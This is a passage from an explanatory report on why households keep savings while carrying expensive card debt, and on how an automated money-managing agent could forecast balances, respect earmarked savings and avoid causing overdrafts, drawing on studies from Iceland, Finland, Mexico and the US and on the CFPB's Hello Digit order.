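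People made a larger share of their gambling, petrol and alcohol purchases from overdrawn accounts, and a smaller share of their holiday and home renovation purchases. The share for gambling was 18% above that of the average category, and the share for holidays was 6% below. Co-holding was also about 13% more likely to start on a day when someone gambled. Gathergood and Olafsson take this as a sign of mental accounting, in which people assign some kinds of spending to borrowed money and others to their own.

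This evidence is suggestive at best. The chance that a spell starts on any given day is only about 1.1%, so a 13% increase raises it to 1.2%, and the full statistical model accounts for 0.3% of the variation in when spells begin. Gathergood and Olafsson say they haven't shown cause and effect. The tests for shocks also cover only unexpected events, so they would miss someone who keeps cash for an insurance premium due next week.

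An earlier version of *The Coholding Puzzle* also attributed coholding to a desire for a savings buffer. The published paper drops that claim and explains that the Icelandic data can't test it well, since an overdraft there is as easy to spend as a deposit and banks don't cut the limit when a customer repays. An agent in Iceland could therefore repay an overdraft from savings at little risk, because the customer could borrow the money back the next day. An agent repaying a credit card in the US can't count on the customer being able to do the same.

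### Partners and minimum payments in Finland

A household's finances can look odd because two partners manage their money separately. If one partner has €2,000 in savings and the other owes €2,000 on a card, the couple co-holds savings and debt even though neither partner does. Using records from a large Finnish bank, Vihriälä (2025), in *Intra-household Frictions, Anchoring, and the Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, found that couples co-hold 42% more relative to income when measured as a unit than as individuals. In a 2022 draft with the same headline results, Vihriälä reported that about 30% of the average couple's co-holding disappeared when each partner's accounts were considered alone.

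In February 2015, a bank let all its mortgage customers stop repaying principal for up to a year, which made it possible to test whether partners cooperate. A couple could use the freed cash to pay off unsecured debt at about 7%, in effect replacing it with mortgage debt at 1.3%. If partners pool their money, it shouldn't matter which of them owes the expensive debt. But where only one partner held the mortgage, that person was 8.6 percentage points more likely to accept the offer if all the unsecured debt was their own than if it was all their partner's. Among couples with a joint mortgage, who had to agree on the decision, whose debt it was made little difference.

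An agent connected to both partners' accounts should therefore be cautious about treating the money as shared. Paying her card from his savings would raise the couple's wealth, but he might reasonably object. Vihriälä also found more co-holding in couples that gambled, drank more or later broke up, which suggests that some partners deliberately withhold their savings. Some may also be hiding the money.

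The other main finding from Finland supports the textbook view. People who regularly paid the minimum on their card, or close to it, accounted for 59% of the co-holding by individuals. Many could easily have paid more, since the person had more than a month's income in the bank when making over a third of these low payments. Vihriälä suspects anchoring, in which a number on the bill influences how much people pay even though it doesn't reflect what they can afford.

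Self-control is a poor explanation for these payments. The bank's cards combined debit and credit, so customers could use the same card to borrow and to spend their savings, and many of the low payers had plenty of unused credit. Someone trying to limit their own spending would be unlikely to keep both the savings and the credit within reach. Vihriälä can't say how much of the co-holding anchoring causes, but *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, a US study by Keys and Wang, gives a rough idea of how common anchoring is. It found that 29% of accounts regularly paid at or near the minimum. When card companies changed the formula for the minimum, payments on between 9% and 20% of all accounts changed more than a shortage of cash could explain.

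Finnish co-holding also lasted much longer than Icelandic co-holding. Two-thirds of the households with at least €500 of expensive debt and €1,500 in deposits were still in that position a year later. The Finnish threshold leaves out the small balances that make up much of the Icelandic data, and card debt tends to persist from one bill to the next. The household in the example, with $1,500 in both debt and deposits, is much closer to the Finnish cases, where an agent could save the household money.

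### Encouraging 3.1 million customers to save

Records of what people already do can't easily show why they do it. In *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?*, Medina and Pagel (2025) instead analysed an experiment in which the Mexican bank Banorte divided 3.1 million customers at random. According to a 2023 draft by Medina and Pagel, about 2.7 million of them received text messages for seven weeks in autumn 2019 encouraging them to save, and about 375,000 received none. Card debt at the bank cost an average of 35.2% a year, and current accounts paid no interest.

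Theories of co-holding differ on how people would respond to such a message. Suppose people hold cash because some bills require it, or in case the bank cuts their credit. A message that makes them more patient would lead them to spend less and pay down the card, since their need for cash hasn't changed and the card is their most expensive debt. A message that makes them worry about running out of cash would lead them to borrow more and keep the money as cash. But if people keep savings separate to restrain themselves or a partner, they would spend less and save more without changing their card debt.

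Medina and Pagel found the third pattern among the quarter of cardholders whom machine learning predicted would respond most. These people cut their spending and raised their savings by 4.9%, or $206 a month after adjusting for Mexican prices, while their card debt didn't change. Customers already paying card interest also left the new savings in the bank. At Banorte's rate, someone who kept $206 in a current account instead of repaying the card gave up about $6 a month.

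The estimated rise in savings varied between drafts, from 5.7% in 2021 (Medina and Pagel) to 6.1% in 2022 (Medina and Pagel) and 5.1% in 2023, partly because the drafts defined the most responsive group differently. The result for card debt stayed the same, but its interpretation changed. The 2023 draft concluded that people mentally separate savings from debt, while the published paper describes the pattern as consistent with people controlling themselves or a partner. The published paper's claim is stronger because it gives people a reason for the separation.

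The experiment doesn't exclude the simpler explanation that customers did as the message suggested and never thought about the card. All seven messages encouraged customers to keep more money in the bank, and none mentioned debt. Customers who simply followed the message would produce the same figures as those deliberately keeping money away from a spendthrift partner.

Medina and Pagel also point to the wording of the most effective message, which called the bank "the safest money box" and so hinted at locking money away. It raised savings by about 8.1%. But their slides from a Bank of England workshop show that a message about what other customers of the same age were saving, which had nothing to do with locking money away, raised savings by 7.8%. The difference between the two effects is not statistically significant.

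Fewer than 1% of these customers had a savings account, so the extra money sat in the current account they used for everyday spending. Any separate pot existed only in their minds. An agent would have seen one balance with no label, and a bank's sweep would have moved all of it.

In OpenAI's sample conversation, ChatGPT suggests automatically moving $500 a month into savings, which is a stronger version of the Banorte messages. If someone with card debt followed this advice, it could create the co-holding that another agent would then try to undo.

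### Emptying a pot or locking it

Earmarking savings can lead people to borrow even when they have the money. Sussman and O'Brien (2016), in *Knowing When to Spend*, asked people how they would cover an unexpected expense if they had savings but could borrow at a much higher interest rate than the savings earned. People were more willing to borrow when the savings were for something responsible, such as a child's education, than when they were for something less worthy. They would have felt guilty about spending money saved for a responsible purpose.

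Suppose the example household gets a $600 dental bill. Putting it on the card and leaving the savings alone costs $120 over a year:

$600 × (0.24 − 0.04) = $120

The household is entitled to pay $120 to avoid feeling that it had raided the college fund, though it may never have calculated that cost. An agent can do harm by emptying the fund to pay off the card, because the household would have paid to protect that money. It can also do harm by locking the fund or giving it a name that makes the household reluctant to spend it, since the household may then borrow at 24% in the next emergency. Budgeting apps that invite users to name their savings goals could have the same effect without moving any money.

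Separate savings can also reduce borrowing. *Saving More to Borrow Less*, a study in Chile, found that access to free savings accounts lowered participants' short-term debt by about 20%, and that people who suffered an economic shock had less need to cut back. The results probably differ from Sussman and O'Brien's because these participants were willing to use their savings when something went wrong. An agent that sets up a pot could agree with the person at the start on what counts as a good reason to withdraw from it.

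Some people want to be kept from spending their money. Brune, Chyn and Kerwin, in *Pay Me Later*, studied workers who could choose to receive part of their wages three months late, with no interest. The scheme was popular, even though a textbook saver would have no use for it. Participants saved more and spent the money on large purchases, and after two more rounds they had made lasting improvements to their homes. A follow-up experiment suggested that self-control was part of the attraction. An agent that released the deferred wages early would have removed a restriction the workers had chosen.

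### Testing whether a person endorses a pot

A pot of money can cost little and last for years without its owner wanting it. The Finnish minimum payers kept theirs for years, probably without thinking about it. It is much clearer that the workers who deferred their wages wanted theirs, because they knew the terms, chose before they were tempted to spend the money, and could decline the next round. An agent can look for the same features in an ordinary savings account.

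| Test | Result that suggests neglect | Result that suggests a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees both rates and the yearly cost, and has to choose | Moves the money | Keeps the pot and can say why |
| The expense the pot is for arrives | Pays some other way | Spends the pot, then refills it |
| The pot comes up for renewal | Lets it lapse | Sets it up again |
| The person once cleared the card from savings | The card stayed clear | The debt came back |

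The first test requires a choice because a lack of response doesn't show whether someone endorses their separate pots. Gathergood and Olafsson cite a large Australian field experiment by Batista, Mao and Sussman in which telling customers about their co-holding and what it cost made no significant difference to their repayments. Some of those customers may have endorsed their pots, while others may never have read the message. In the US, new disclosures on card bills led fewer than 1% of accounts to adopt the suggested higher payment, which looks more like inattention than deliberate refusal.

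Even a deliberate answer can reflect habit. People tend to value what they have simply because they have it, which Thaler called the endowment effect, and a household asked whether it wants to give up its savings may say no for that reason alone. An agent could instead ask, "If your card were clear and this account were empty, would you borrow $1,500 at 24% to fill it?" Borrowing would put the household back in its current financial position. A household that has only been neglecting its debt will probably say no. One with a premium due might say that it would borrow $620, and the agent would then know how much of the savings is already committed.

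That question works less well for self-control, because a person can sincerely say they wouldn't borrow to fill the account, agree to clear the card, and then run the balance up again. The last test in the table works better. Suppose the household uses its $1,500 in savings to clear its card, and the debt grows steadily back to $1,500 over the following year. It pays $180 in card interest that year, instead of paying $360 and earning $60 on its savings, so it is $120 better off in interest. After that, it pays $360 a year and earns nothing, which is $60 a year worse than before the agent helped, and its savings are gone.

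The household got $1,500 of extra spending in return, which did no harm if it enjoyed every dollar. But the pot may have been meant to prevent that spending. An agent could check whether the household has paid off its card before and what happened afterwards. Without that history, it could repay the card in stages and check after each payment whether the debt was coming back.

### Whose judgement counts

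Suppose the household gives different answers on different days. Economists normally judge what is good for people by what they choose, and that stops working when the choice depends on how or when someone asks. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offered a way to keep as much of the approach as possible. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d covers everything else about the setting, such as the time of day, the default, or the name on the account. They then say that x is better than y for a person, written x P* y, when

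y is not in C(X, d) for any relevant situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available

Here C(X, d) is what the person chooses, or would choose, in that situation. The rule ranks x above y only if the person never picks y when x is available. If they sometimes pick x and sometimes y, the rule doesn't rank the two options.

The word "relevant" allows an observer to set some choices aside, for example when there is good evidence that the person misunderstood their options. Applied to the household, the rule might work like this:

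| What the household knows | What it chooses |
|---|---|
| Only that the account is labelled "car" | Leave the savings alone |
| The $300 gain, with no reminder of the premium | Clear the card |
| Both rates and the $620 premium | Repay $880 and keep $620 |

If all three choices count, none of the options is better than another. But the household didn't know what its savings were costing it when it made the first choice, and it had forgotten a bill when it made the second. Based on the third choice alone, repaying $880 is better than either alternative. The agent reaches that answer from the household's own judgement, without having to decide whether keeping money in separate pots is rational.

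On this view, an economist's disagreement is no reason to discard a household's choice. If the household knows both rates, remembers every bill and still keeps all $1,500 in the account, its choice counts. An agent can occasionally remind the household what the choice costs, but it has no grounds for moving the money.

One objection is that deciding which choices to discard lets the observer's opinions back in. Anyone who looks hard enough can find something a person failed to understand. The risk is greater when the observer sells the product the person would switch to. A bank that earns more when customers move cash into its brokerage funds has a reason to call every idle balance a misunderstanding. It would be safer to discard a choice only when the agent can name the missing fact, tell the person, and let them choose again.

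Self-control is harder, because the person may not be missing any facts. On payday the household puts $200 into the "car" savings, and on Saturday it wants the money back for concert tickets, having understood the options both times. Many economists would side with the payday decision because they think people plan better when temptation is further away, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives it no automatic priority. The household may have been too strict on payday, and a concert is a good use of money.

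An agent can avoid settling that argument by asking what should happen if the household wants the money back. It could ask this when the household sets up the pot, and offer immediate release, a day's wait, or a lock until a date the household picks. If the household chooses the day's wait, the agent has its instructions for Saturday, and the household can still go to the concert if it asks for the money on Friday.

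## Can account records show when money will be needed?

Even after a household confirms that its "car" savings are for insurance, the agent may still not know when the household will need the money. That date determines what the agent can do with the money until then. Account records should show when money is needed more clearly than what it is for, because most bills recur and banks record the day of every payment.

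### Bills that fall just before payday

A bill's date can matter more than its size. The household in the example has $140 in its current account on the evening of 2 July and gets paid the next day. A $150 phone bill on 2 July would overdraw the account, while a $600 bill on 4 July would come out of the new pay.

The cleanest evidence comes from a natural experiment with water bills in Jerusalem, which Dahan and Nisan describe in *Late Payments, Liquidity Constraints and the Mismatch between Due Dates and Paydays*. The water company reads meters by hand, a few neighbourhoods at a time, and gives customers 18 days to pay from the day it sends the bill. A household's due date therefore shifts more or less at random from one bill to the next, and sometimes falls just before its welfare benefits arrive.

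Dahan and Nisan compared the same low-income households across different bills. Working-age people on income support were 10.3 percentage points more likely to pay late when their benefits came the day after the due date. The effect on low-income pensioners was smaller, though Dahan and Nisan report it as 3.7 points in one place and about 6 in another. The average bill was only about $110, and someone who paid four weeks late owed about $12 in late fees.

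The same households paid on time when the date suited them, so a difference in character or income can't explain their late payments. An agent that saw only the late payments might wrongly conclude that these households were careless.

The US government pays about 28 million Social Security recipients on the second, third or fourth Wednesday of the month, depending on their day of birth, so they wait either 28 or 35 days between payments. Baugh, Leary and Wang (2017), in *When Is It Hard to Make Ends Meet?*, followed 33,825 of these households through an app that combined their bank and card records. On an average day, 0.7% of them had an overdraft. The daily rate was 5% higher during the longer pay periods, even though anyone could look up the schedule in advance. Online borrowing from payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans until the next payday, was also 16% higher in those periods.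 Separate records from lenders' shops showed a 31% increase.

The overdraft effect is small in absolute terms. A 5% increase on 0.7% a day is roughly one extra overdraft per hundred households over 35 days. *Effects of Income Payment Timing on Financial Shortfalls*, another study of Social Security recipients, supports the general pattern. It found that people became more likely to run short as the pay cycle went on.

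Social Security recipients paid on the fourth Wednesday of the month had fewer shortfalls than those paid on the second. The Center for Retirement Research's *Timing of Social Security Checks is Key*, which describes a later version of the work, explains that the fourth-Wednesday group can pay its big bills at the start of the month and then live on what remains. The second-Wednesday group may have spent too much by the time the rent is due.

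Households could avoid this by moving their due dates, but few seem to. The second and fourth Wednesdays are two weeks apart, yet Baugh and colleagues found that the two groups' bills fell only about a day apart on average. They estimated that an extra week between income and bills raised bounced checks by 34% and overdrafts by 10%, though the overdraft increase could easily be due to chance.

An agent could therefore suggest changing a bill's due date instead of moving money. In a 2021 experiment with 3,402 borrowers, *Are Borrowers Paid to Repay* found that people were more likely to repay a loan when the lender moved its due date to their payday. *Adjusting your bill due dates*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, says that some billers will change a date on request but many people don't know they can ask. If the example household's landlord accepted rent on 4 July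 instead of 1 July, the current account would never fall below $1,500 before payday.

### Forecasting the lowest balance before payday

An agent deciding how much cash to sweep needs to know how low the balance will go before the next income arrives. For each day t until then, it works out

balance on day t = B − P − bills due by t − everyday spending by t

B is the current balance and P is the total of pending payments, which the bank hasn't yet deducted. If the forecast is right, the agent can move up to the smallest of these daily figures without causing an overdraft. For the example household on 20 June, with nothing pending, that limit is the $140 left on the evening of 2 July.

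The agent must first find the recurring items. Baugh and colleagues grouped payments from the same household that shared a category and a description, such as "Citi Credit Card". They counted a group as a monthly bill if it contained at least ten payments and averaged between 0.5 and 1.5 payments a month. This identified 127,263 bills.

*Harnessing naturally occurring data to measure the response of spending to income* (Gelman, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used a stricter rule, which required payments to be at least $30, recur at regular intervals and match to the cent. That rule works well for rent and subscriptions but misses most electricity bills, so an agent would need something closer to the looser rule.

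The next job is to estimate each bill's date and amount. Baugh and colleagues couldn't see contractual due dates, so they used the day of the month on which the household most often paid. Averaging the dates would be a mistake for bills around the turn of the month. If a household paid its rent on the 31st, the 1st, the 1st and the 2nd, the average is about the 9th. For part of their analysis, Baugh and colleagues avoided this by starting the count on the 24th, the least common due date:

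shifted date = (date − 24) mod 31

The four payments become 7, 8, 8 and 9. Their average is 8, which converts back to the 1st. If the bill is fixed, the agent can use the latest payment to estimate the amount. If the bill varies, one of the higher past amounts is a safer estimate than the average, which would be too low about half the time.

A card purchase can cause an overdraft days after the bank authorises it, because the shop may not collect the money straight away. If other payments empty the account in the meantime, the customer can be charged a fee on a purchase they could afford when they made it. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights Issue 37 Winter 2024* (2024) describes some of these fees as unfair, and CFPB's *Navy Federal Credit Union Consent Order* (2024) covers customers who were charged them between October 2020 and December 2022. An agent should subtract a purchase from the available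 cash as soon as the bank authorises it, unless the displayed balance already accounts for it.

The agent also has to allow for how long transfers take. If money comes back from savings the same day, the agent can correct an error on 30 June, just before the rent goes out. If the transfer takes two business days, the agent has to start it earlier and can't respond in time to a payment that first appears on 30 June.

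Everyday spending is harder to predict because it is uneven. Gelman and colleagues studied about 23,000 app users with regular pay and found that they spent about 70% more than their daily average on payday, and that spending stayed high for at least four more days. Around 40% of the excess came from recurring payments that happened to follow payday, and spending on coffee and fast food rose only slightly. The rest of the excess was mostly among people with little cash. The third of users with the least cash had enough in the bank for five days' spending on average, compared with 159 days for the third with the most.

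If a household spends more just after payday, an agent that projects that rate forward will expect the money to run out sooner than it will. An agent that assumes an even rate will overestimate the cash left in the first week. The agent should compare each day with the same point in earlier pay periods.

Finally, the agent simulates many possible versions of the days until payday and counts how often the balance falls below zero. Suppose the example household's daily spending averages $30 with a standard deviation of $25, and that one day's spending doesn't affect the next. Over twelve days, the total then has a standard deviation of about $87:

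$25 × √12 ≈ $87

| Amount swept on 20 June | Expected balance on 2 July | Chance of an overdraft | Interest earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $140 | 5% | $0 |
| $50 | $90 | 15% | 7 cents |
| $100 | $40 | 32% | 14 cents |
| $140 | $0 | 50% | 20 cents |

The agent shouldn't move even $50 of the $140 that the single forecast showed as spare. Moving $50 would earn 7 cents but raise the chance of a $35 fee by almost ten percentage points, at an average cost of about $3.40. The household might reduce this risk by cutting back if it noticed its balance getting low. But expensive days tend to come together, for instance when relatives are staying, so a simulation that treats days as independent will underestimate how often a whole fortnight is expensive. It would be better to draw complete past pay periods from the household's records.

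### Bills and income that the forecast misses

The rule that Baugh and colleagues used to identify bills requires about one payment a month, so it would miss an annual car insurance premium. This didn't matter for their study of monthly bills, but an agent needs a separate search for payments made at the same time last year. That search requires at least thirteen months of records, and even then one earlier payment to an insurer is weak evidence that another is coming. A new bill doesn't appear in the records until the household first pays it.

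Account records also give an incomplete picture of spending by cash and check. Households in the Baugh study spent an average of $2,021 a month this way, about 30% of their total spending. The agent can see a $200 cash withdrawal but not whether the money lasted a day or a month. If the household has written a check that the recipient hasn't deposited, the bank balance still includes money the household has already spent.

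When pay is irregular, as it is for someone who drives a taxi or sends invoices, the agent has no fixed payday to forecast to. It has to forecast when money will come in as well as when it will go out, and one client who pays ten days late can make the forecast wrong. Fewer than a third of the roughly 75,000 users Gelman and colleagues started with met their test for regular pay. But the test required payments that typically came 13 to 15 or 26 to 34 days apart, so it also excluded people with regular weekly wages.

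The agent also may not see all of a person's accounts. The average household in the Baugh study appeared to earn $4,535 a month and spend $6,705, which nobody could keep up for long. Some of the missing income probably went into accounts that people hadn't connected to the app, and the data may count some card purchases twice, once at purchase and again when the household paid the card bill. An agent that took these figures literally would forecast an overdraft every month. Overestimating spare cash would be worse. If a household pays its rent from the visible account but its car loan from another, the visible account may seem to have plenty of spare cash that the household actually needs for the loan.

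### Hello Digit's overdrafts

Hello Digit sold automatic saving based on this kind of forecast. Customers paid $5 a month and gave the company access to their checking accounts. Its algorithm analysed each account, calculated when and how much the customer could save, and transferred the money to an account that Digit held on the customer's behalf. According to the CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* (2022), which summarises the regulator's order of 10 August 2022, Digit promised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford", advertised a no-overdraft guarantee, and said it would refund the overdraft fee if one occurred.

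The CFPB found that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts. In *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company*, Goodman and Tilley (2022) describe allegations that the company knew the service had caused 1–2% of its users to overdraw and that the algorithm sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information. Complaints about overdrafts came in daily. The CFPB announced that customers had requested reimbursement nearly 70,000 times since 2017 and that the company often refused.

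The order required Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had wrongly refused. Digit neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its owner, the lender Oportun, said it disagreed with the CFPB but was happy to settle. In a statement quoted by Banking Dive, Oportun said that Digit owed 1,947 customers about $35 each and that fewer than 0.008% of Digit's transfers had caused an overdraft fee.

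Oportun's figure and the figure of 1–2% of users can both be true. If each transfer has a 0.008% chance of causing a fee, a customer has a 1% chance of at least one fee after about 125 transfers and a 2% chance after about 250. At two transfers a week, that takes between fourteen months and two and a half years. Even a tiny error rate per transfer adds up when software makes transfers frequently, and the risk for people with low balances would have been well above the average.

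Digit's algorithm sometimes took money that a customer was about to need. No algorithm could have avoided every case, but the company could have prevented some by skipping transfers whenever the account data was out of date. Digit guaranteed that it wouldn't take money customers needed, although it had known from the start that its algorithm couldn't precisely predict a safe amount, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022). It also refused refunds it had promised. In a matter unrelated to forecasting, Digit kept a significant amount of the interest on customers' savings after saying it wouldn't.

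The CFPB's legal finding was deception. A company with the same error rate that had described the risk honestly and paid every valid claim would not have broken either promise about overdrafts. It could probably have afforded the refunds. If 2% of users each incurred one $35 fee, refunding them all would have cost an average of 70 cents per user, while each user paid $60 a year for the service.

Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, nonetheless spoke of holding companies to account for "faulty algorithms". Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that the CFPB wanted to make algorithms look bad. The order is better evidence about what a company may promise than about how well software can predict a bank balance.

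### Warnings that leave the person to act

It is safer to use a forecast to warn people and let them move the money themselves. But even a reminder can cause an overdraft if it concerns only one bill, as *Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) shows with an experiment on a Brazilian personal finance platform. According to the trial's registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018), 26,069 users who had recently incurred a late fee on a credit card were randomly assigned to four groups. The trial covered two billing cycles in late 2015. One group got messages early in the cycle about setting money aside for the card, then alerts near the due date. A second got only the alerts, a third got other messages to help test alternative explanations, and a control group of 10,090 got nothing.

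The reminders cut late fees on cards by 14% but raised overdraft fees on checking accounts by 9%. People with a history of overdrafts paid 5% more in total fees, while everyone else paid 15% less. In the earlier results that accompany the registration, 31% of the users who avoided a late card payment incurred an overdraft fee instead. Medina suggests that a reminder can make one task seem more important than it is.

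Suppose someone has $200 in the bank, a $150 card payment due today, a $120 loan payment due tomorrow, and no income until the day after. If they pay the card on time, the loan payment will overdraw the account by $70. An agent designed only to prevent late card payments would make this mistake faster and more reliably than a person with a reminder. Before paying, an agent should forecast the lowest balance that would follow the payment. If that balance is below zero, the agent should compare the late fee with the overdraft fee or look for money elsewhere.

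Ben-David, Mintz and Sade tested warnings based on the whole account in *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention*. Mint, a budgeting app with more than 20 million users in the US and Canada, used a model to estimate the chance that a user's balance would go negative in the coming week. The model combined many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Its inputs included the user's income, number of accounts, balance trends, past overdraft fees, and how often they made purchases. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, Mint emailed the user a warning.

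The experiment ran for four months in 2018. Ben-David and colleagues randomly divided 39,607 of the users above the threshold into four groups. One group received no warnings. The other three received Mint's existing message, a shorter one with a heading about avoiding fees, or the same short message with a heading about saving money.

| Message | Change in fees after one week | Change over four months | Average saving over four months |
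|---|---|---|---|
| Mint's existing message | −5.3% | −3.3% | $9.33 |
| Short, about avoiding fees | −9.25% | −8.9% | $25.16 |
| Short, about saving money | −9.44% | −4.9% | $13.85 |

The warnings helped only a little. People who received none averaged 8.08 fees in four months, or about $280 at $35 each, and even the best message prevented less than a tenth of that amount. Only about 30% of recipients opened any of the emails. The effect over the full four months was reliable only among people earning at least about $70,000 a year. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that people on low incomes may avoid bad news about their accounts, have too much else to deal with, or lack a cheaper way to borrow.

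An earlier study, *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, found more promising effects among people with less education and financial literacy. People who answered survey questions about overdrafts went on to incur fewer fees. They made fewer purchases when their balance was low and cancelled some automatic withdrawals. An agent can't cut back on purchases for them, and it would need permission to cancel withdrawals.

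The Mint results don't show how accurate the forecasts were. Over the four months, 81% of users in the experiment incurred at least one fee, but the model predicted overdrafts one week ahead. People who average two fees a month would often have incurred one in the week after a randomly timed warning too. The experiment also left out everyone below the threshold, so it couldn't measure how many overdrafts the model missed.

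### How accurate a forecast has to be

The accuracy an agent needs depends on which way it moves the money. Suppose it expects an overdraft and moves $300 from savings to the current account for a week. If the warning was false, the household loses 23 cents in interest:

$300 × 0.04 × 7/365 = $0.23

If the warning is correct, the household avoids a $35 fee, so the transfer is worth making even if only one warning in 150 is correct. Mint's forecasts were very probably accurate enough for that. Acting on them would have helped the 70% of people who never opened an email, provided they had savings they would not need for a week.

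A sweep in the other direction needs a far better forecast. The $500 sweep breaks even when it causes an overdraft about 2% of the time, but few people would accept that rate. At one sweep a month, it would give more than a fifth of households a fee each year in return for interest that, on average, only just covered the fees. A more reasonable target is that no more than one household in a hundred should incur a fee in a year because of the agent. If every sweep carries the same independent risk, the target implies these limits:

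| Sweeps per year | Highest acceptable chance of an overdraft per sweep |
|---|---|
| 12 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 104 | About 1 in 10,300 |
| 365 | About 1 in 36,000 |

Digit's reported rate of 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500, would just meet the target at two transfers a week. Bud's agent, which moves money continuously, would need an even lower rate if it made a transfer every day. Making fewer, larger sweeps wouldn't easily solve the problem, because a larger sweep leaves less cash in the account.

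By the rule of thumb for problem-free transfers, checking a rate like 1 in 1,200 would take about 3,600 sweeps in a row without an overdraft, so a company has to test the forecast across many households. It should report the results separately for people with irregular pay or low balances, because a good average could hide a group for whom one sweep in fifty goes wrong. It should also count how many households incur a fee each year and what share of transfers cause one.

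An agent could reasonably sweep cash on its own if a household has steady pay, at least thirteen months of records and a simulated lowest balance that stays well above zero, with a further margin for unexpected expenses. If the agent causes a fee, the company should refund it without making the customer argue. For the example household, the agent should leave the money in the current account.

Paying off the card is different, because the household can't count on getting that money back. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could miss the $620 premium if it stops at payday, because the premium is due six days later.

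## How much cash must stay within reach?

Households need a cash buffer for pay that doesn't arrive and for expenses that even an accurate forecast of their bills would miss, such as a broken boiler. Many have very little. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 63% of adults said they would cover a $400 emergency with cash, savings or a card they would pay off at the next statement. That share has been the same since 2022. Another 12% said they couldn't pay at all.

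Emergencies often cost more than $400. In the same survey, 59% of adults had faced at least one major unexpected expense in the past year. The most common were vehicle repairs, home repairs and medical bills, each with a median cost of between $1,000 and $2,000. Income also varied at least occasionally for 30% of adults, and 11% had struggled to pay bills because their income varied.

Only 63% of adults would have covered a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, but 70% said they could pay at least $500 from savings alone. So at least about 7% have the savings but would still borrow or find the money some other way. The Federal Reserve suggests they may want to keep their cash for other expenses.

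The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Weathering Volatility 2.0* estimates from 2013 to 2018 bank records that families need about six weeks' take-home income in liquid assets to get through a dip in income and a spike in spending at the same time, and that 65% have less. Slightly less than three weeks' income is enough for either shock alone. The Star Tribune's *Even in strong economy, most families don't have enough emergency savings* puts the six-week buffer at about $5,000 for a middle-income family, which typically has $2,000.

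The buffer therefore has to double if the two shocks can coincide. If each happened in one month out of ten, independently of the other, they would coincide about once every eight years. They probably coincide more often than that, because they often have a common cause. An illness, for example, can both reduce someone's pay and bring a medical bill.

The household in the example spends about $2,300 a month, including rent. If its take-home pay is similar, six weeks' income is about $3,200. On 20 June it has $3,400 in its two accounts, but it needs $1,400 for rent and $620 for car insurance, which leaves $1,380. An agent that insisted on a six-week buffer wouldn't repay any of the card debt for a long time. Whether that is too cautious depends on how else the household could get money in an emergency.

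### How federal workers coped with late pay

The US government shut down from 1 to 16 October 2013. Affected workers received about 40% less than usual in one fortnightly paycheck, and got the missing money within two weeks. In *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock*, Gelman, Kariv and colleagues (2015) used records from a finance app to compare these workers with others on the same pay schedule whose pay wasn't interrupted. The affected workers lost no income in the end, so the comparison shows the effect of a cash shortage alone.

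The median worker had enough in checking and savings accounts to cover eight days of average spending, but only five days just before payday. Among the third of workers with the least cash, the typical balance on the day before payday was zero.

The short paycheck reduced pay by the equivalent of 3.9 days' average spending. Workers made up the difference in several ways.

| Response | Days of average spending |
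|---|---|
| Used money in the bank | 1.83 |
| Spent less, apart from mortgage and card payments | 1.73 |
| Postponed or reduced mortgage payments | 0.31 |
| Postponed or reduced card payments | 0.22 |
| Moved less money to other accounts | 0.09 |

These estimates are approximate, since they add up to slightly more than the shortfall. Gelman and colleagues also found that workers spent 58 cents less for every dollar of missing pay, but that figure includes bills they had only postponed. Workers also spent less on coffee and fast food, so they did go without some things.

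Delaying the mortgage payment was an especially cheap way to free up cash. Many workers who would have paid in the second week of October paid in the last two weeks instead, which costs nothing if the payment arrives within the month it is due. If it arrives later, many lenders allow a grace period, but some charge 4–6% of the late payment, or $52 to $78 on a $1,300 payment.

Workers whose card payments fell due during the short pay period postponed some of them, and their card balances stayed higher for a billing cycle or two. Those whose due dates came before the short paycheck had already paid, and their balances didn't rise. The pattern was the same for mortgages, where people who usually paid early in the month could no longer postpone the payment.

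An agent that pays every bill as soon as it arrives would put everyone in that position. Suppose a worker has $1,500 on 15 October, when a $1,200 paycheck arrives instead of the usual $2,000. Over the next two weeks, the worker spends $1,050 on everyday expenses and $500 on a car loan. A $1,300 mortgage payment is due by the end of the month.

| | Mortgage still to pay | Agent paid it on 1 October |
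|---|---|---|
| Balance before pay on 15 October | $1,500 | $200 |
| After the short paycheck | $2,700 | $1,400 |
| 28 October, after spending and the car loan | $1,150 | −$150 |
| 29 October, after $2,800 in pay and back pay | $3,950 | $2,650 |
| After any remaining mortgage payment | $2,650 | $2,650 |

The worker ends up with the same amount either way, before any fees, but paying early causes an overdraft. It also gives up about $4 in interest that the $1,300 could have earned in savings at 4%.

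Early payment helps someone who carries a card balance, because interest builds up daily. Paying $500 three weeks early on a card at 24% saves about $6.90, which is worthwhile if plenty of cash is left. An agent should pay most other bills a few days before the deadline, to leave time to fix a failed transfer. Some people pay their bills straight after payday so that they can't spend the money on anything else, and an agent should not change that habit.

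Postponing bills only helps for a few weeks. Steven Tadelis, an economist who studied the shutdown, told the Washington Examiner that "the picture changes" if pay is more than a couple of weeks late or never arrives. The shutdown was also national news, and some utilities, credit unions and car dealerships advertised flexible payment terms. A freelancer with one late client might get less flexibility.

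### If the lender cuts the credit limit

Earlier, it seemed best for the household to repay $880 of its card debt and keep $620 for the insurance. That leaves no emergency savings, but the household could usually borrow the $880 again.

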